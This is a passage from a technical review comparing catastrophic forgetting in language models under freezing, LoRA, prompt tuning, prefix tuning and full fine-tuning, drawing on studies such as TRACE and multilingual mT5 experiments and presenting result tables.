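| Classifier and a small layer before it | 99.5% | 3.1 |
| LoRA on the last layer | 100.0% | 2.9 |
| LoRA on all layers | 99.7% | 2.6 |

Forgetting drops sharply once more than about 95% of the weights are frozen, and training only the classifier protects old tasks almost as well as LoRA. Pandey concludes that freezing matters more than the low rank of LoRA's updates, but calls this a hypothesis. Pandey's table doesn't report accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction in forgetting comes from the model learning less.

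The evidence on gradual unfreezing, in which training releases more and more layers, is indirect. Pandey compared the average hidden vectors of four tasks in GPT-2 but did not measure forgetting for gradual unfreezing. The vectors' cosine similarity was 0.998 when only the output layer was trainable, 0.994 and 0.991 under two broader schedules, and 0.854 under full fine-tuning. In a related test, accuracy was 67.1% with a fully frozen backbone and 70.1% with full fine-tuning, so freezing lowered accuracy only slightly there. Because the similarities compare different tasks, they do not show how far the vectors for one old text moved.

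Pandey tested no prompts. A shared prompt of 200 tokens lost nearly all fifteen tasks even though it is only about 0.03% of the size of T5-large, so freezing a large share of the weights does not by itself prevent forgetting. Freezing the backbone keeps the starting features the same for every task, but a shared prompt can still move them a long way, as the drift formulas showed. Pandey's argument applies better to a small or slowly trained prompt, or to separate frozen prompts for each task.

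LoRA can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained five chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights on eight tasks, including summarising council meetings, completing Python code and solving arithmetic problems. The table gives the average score after the last task. The score just after learning is that average plus the average loss reported in the paper.

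| Model | Full fine-tuning, just after learning | Full fine-tuning, final | LoRA, just after learning | LoRA, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 57.0 | 48.7 | 58.4 | 12.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 56.9 | 49.9 | 64.5 | 28.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.6 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 57.6 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 31.6 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 58.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 43.8 |

On four of the five models, LoRA learned the tasks at least about as well as full fine-tuning, but then forgot far more. Pandey's LoRA and this one both froze more than 99% of the model, so the frozen share can't explain why their results differ. Replaying a tenth of the old data prevented the forgetting on all five models and left their final scores between 51.7 and 56.9.

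### Keeping pre-trained abilities

In *TRACE*, full fine-tuning protected the tuned tasks better than LoRA did, but it reduced the model's existing general abilities more. Training on the eight tasks cut the accuracy of LLaMA-2 13B on school mathematics problems from 28.8% to 2%. Some abilities improved. For example, the 7B model's score on a test of question answering in eleven languages rose from 23.5 to 33.2.

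The most direct evidence on prompts is about languages. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, Google's multilingual version of T5, to summarise English how-to articles. They used five model sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion weights, and either full fine-tuning or a prompt of 100 tokens. They then asked for summaries of articles in 17 other languages, each in the language of the article. Pre-training had taught mT5 to write all of these languages, so an English summary of a Thai article shows that tuning had suppressed its ability to write Thai.

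The scores below measure overlap with a reference summary, for the largest model.

| Language of the article | Prompt tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English (used in training) | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| Thai | 37.4 | 30.1 |
| Czech | 30.7 | 26.0 |
| Vietnamese | 38.0 | 34.0 |
| Russian | 29.2 | 27.2 |
| Spanish | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Hindi | 17.9 | 23.1 |
| Chinese | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Average of all 17 other languages | 32.1 | 31.3 |

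Prompt tuning learned the English task less well but scored higher in 11 of the other 17 languages. Its average lead was less than a point because it scored much lower in Chinese and Hindi. The advantage also depended on model size, and with the smallest model, prompt tuning scored lower in every language except Hindi.

Prompt tuning did not prevent the model from drifting into English. The largest model wrote Russian for 84.4% of the Russian articles with prompt tuning and 57.5% with full fine-tuning. For the smallest model, the figures were 10.1% and 0.0%. With full fine-tuning, the drift appeared within the first 5,000 training steps, when more than 60% of the characters in the output for Russian and Thai articles were already ASCII, a sign of English. With prompt tuning, unwanted English increased gradually as training continued.

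Longer prompts made the model more likely to answer in the wrong language. For Thai, increasing the prompt from 1 to 10 tokens on the largest model raised the summary score by 4.8 points, but the model wrote in Thai less reliably. Increasing it to 100 tokens lowered both the score and the reliability. A longer prompt learns the English task better, but it also has more capacity to learn that every answer should be in English.

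Native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi also read 50 outputs from each method. The fully fine-tuned model often switched languages mid-sentence, while the prompted model usually kept to one language, though that language was sometimes English. In Hindi, some training runs of the prompt produced many more all-English summaries than others, which explains the prompt's low average.

Two details of the set-up may make the prompt results look too good. The prompts were attached to a version of mT5 that had received another 100,000 steps of multilingual training, which could have improved its ability in the other languages. For both methods, Vu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint that scored best on examples in the target language, so their tables leave out much of the late drift. Someone with only English data could not choose checkpoints this way.

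Full fine-tuning usually did better than prompts when the model only had to understand another language. In answering questions about Arabic passages, for example, the largest model scored 88.6 with full fine-tuning and 83.6 with prompts. The advantage of prompts seems to be limited to writing, where a drift into English ruins the whole answer.

Vu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing 1% of unlabelled text in the other languages into the training data, kept the model writing in the right language in every condition. With prompt tuning, it improved the Russian and Thai summaries but made the French and Vietnamese ones worse. The second split the prompt into a language half and a task half, so that the English half could be swapped for a Thai one at test time. It helped smaller models a lot but did not help the largest. Without either remedy, the best score from tuning on English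 alone was lower than that of a model tuned on summaries in all the languages, by 5.8 points for Vietnamese and 12.8 points for Thai.

Methods that apply a correction only where it is relevant can avoid some of this damage. Peng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2 on medical questions, exam questions and financial news in turn, then tested it on easy science questions outside the training data. The original model scored 74.4%, the fully fine-tuned model scored 42.6%, and their retrieval system scored 76.0%. Attaching prompts only to matching inputs should protect abilities in the same way, a protection that is missing when a prompt is attached to every input.

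LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting either. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that four chat models from the LLaMA and Mistral families, tuned with LoRA on one task after another, lost general ability, the ability to learn from examples in the input, and performance on earlier tasks. The losses were larger on tasks that required writing text. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLaMA-2 often lost general abilities even under LoRA methods designed for continual learning.

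### Prefix tuning on recent models

Prefix tuning learns little on more recent language models, and any claim that it forgets less has to account for this. In their PrefixMemory-Tuning experiments, Wang and colleagues trained each method on one example per class and tested it on three classification tasks. The prefix had 32 tokens and LoRA had rank 64. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
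|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, emotions in comments | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, topics of encyclopedia entries | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, BigBench reasoning tasks | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, emotions in comments | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, topics of encyclopedia entries | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, BigBench reasoning tasks | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 |

Prefix tuning is behind LoRA in all six rows, by 21 points on average. The gap is much smaller on Qwen2.5, the newer model, so its size may depend heavily on the backbone or the training settings. The results are also weak evidence of how prefix tuning performs on large datasets, because so little training data was used.

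On the emotions task, LLaMA-2 with a prefix scored little better than guessing among 28 labels. It had almost no performance to lose, so a low forgetting score would be little evidence that it retained the task.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Published experiments that compare prompts, adapters, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same sequence of text tasks are hard to find, even from the past two years. The evidence in favour of prompts comes mostly from experiments on BERT, T5 and mT5, which are much older and smaller than today's leading models.

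*Latent-LoRA* (2026) is the closest comparison, testing several LoRA methods, older remedies for forgetting and one prompt method on T5-large. The prompt method, LFPT5, trains one prompt of about 300 tokens across all tasks and rehearses old tasks with examples it generates. It was competitive on one of the four task sequences and fell behind on the others. Plain sequential LoRA forgot heavily on all four. Because LFPT5 combines a shared prompt with rehearsal, the comparison can't show how much each contributes to its results.

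Other recent benchmarks measure forgetting after a single round of tuning rather than a sequence of tasks. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) tunes models on mathematics or medicine and scores both the new skill and the general abilities that remain. Every method involved a trade-off between the two, and OFT, which rotates the pre-trained weights, often gave the best balance. Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison* trains many methods on the same mathematics data and measures forgetting as the change in the model's loss on Wikipedia text.

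Hugging Face warns in *Beyond LoRA* (2026), its article on these tests, that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. In the company's own results, changing only how ordinary LoRA scales its correction raised the score on the mathematics test from 48.1% to 53.2%.

*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (November 2026) compares LoRA variants with full fine-tuning of the same layers, but doesn't test prompt-based methods. It approximates continual learning by training on a shuffled mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions. The model is trained on all three tasks throughout, so the test can't show whether learning a later task makes it forget an earlier one.
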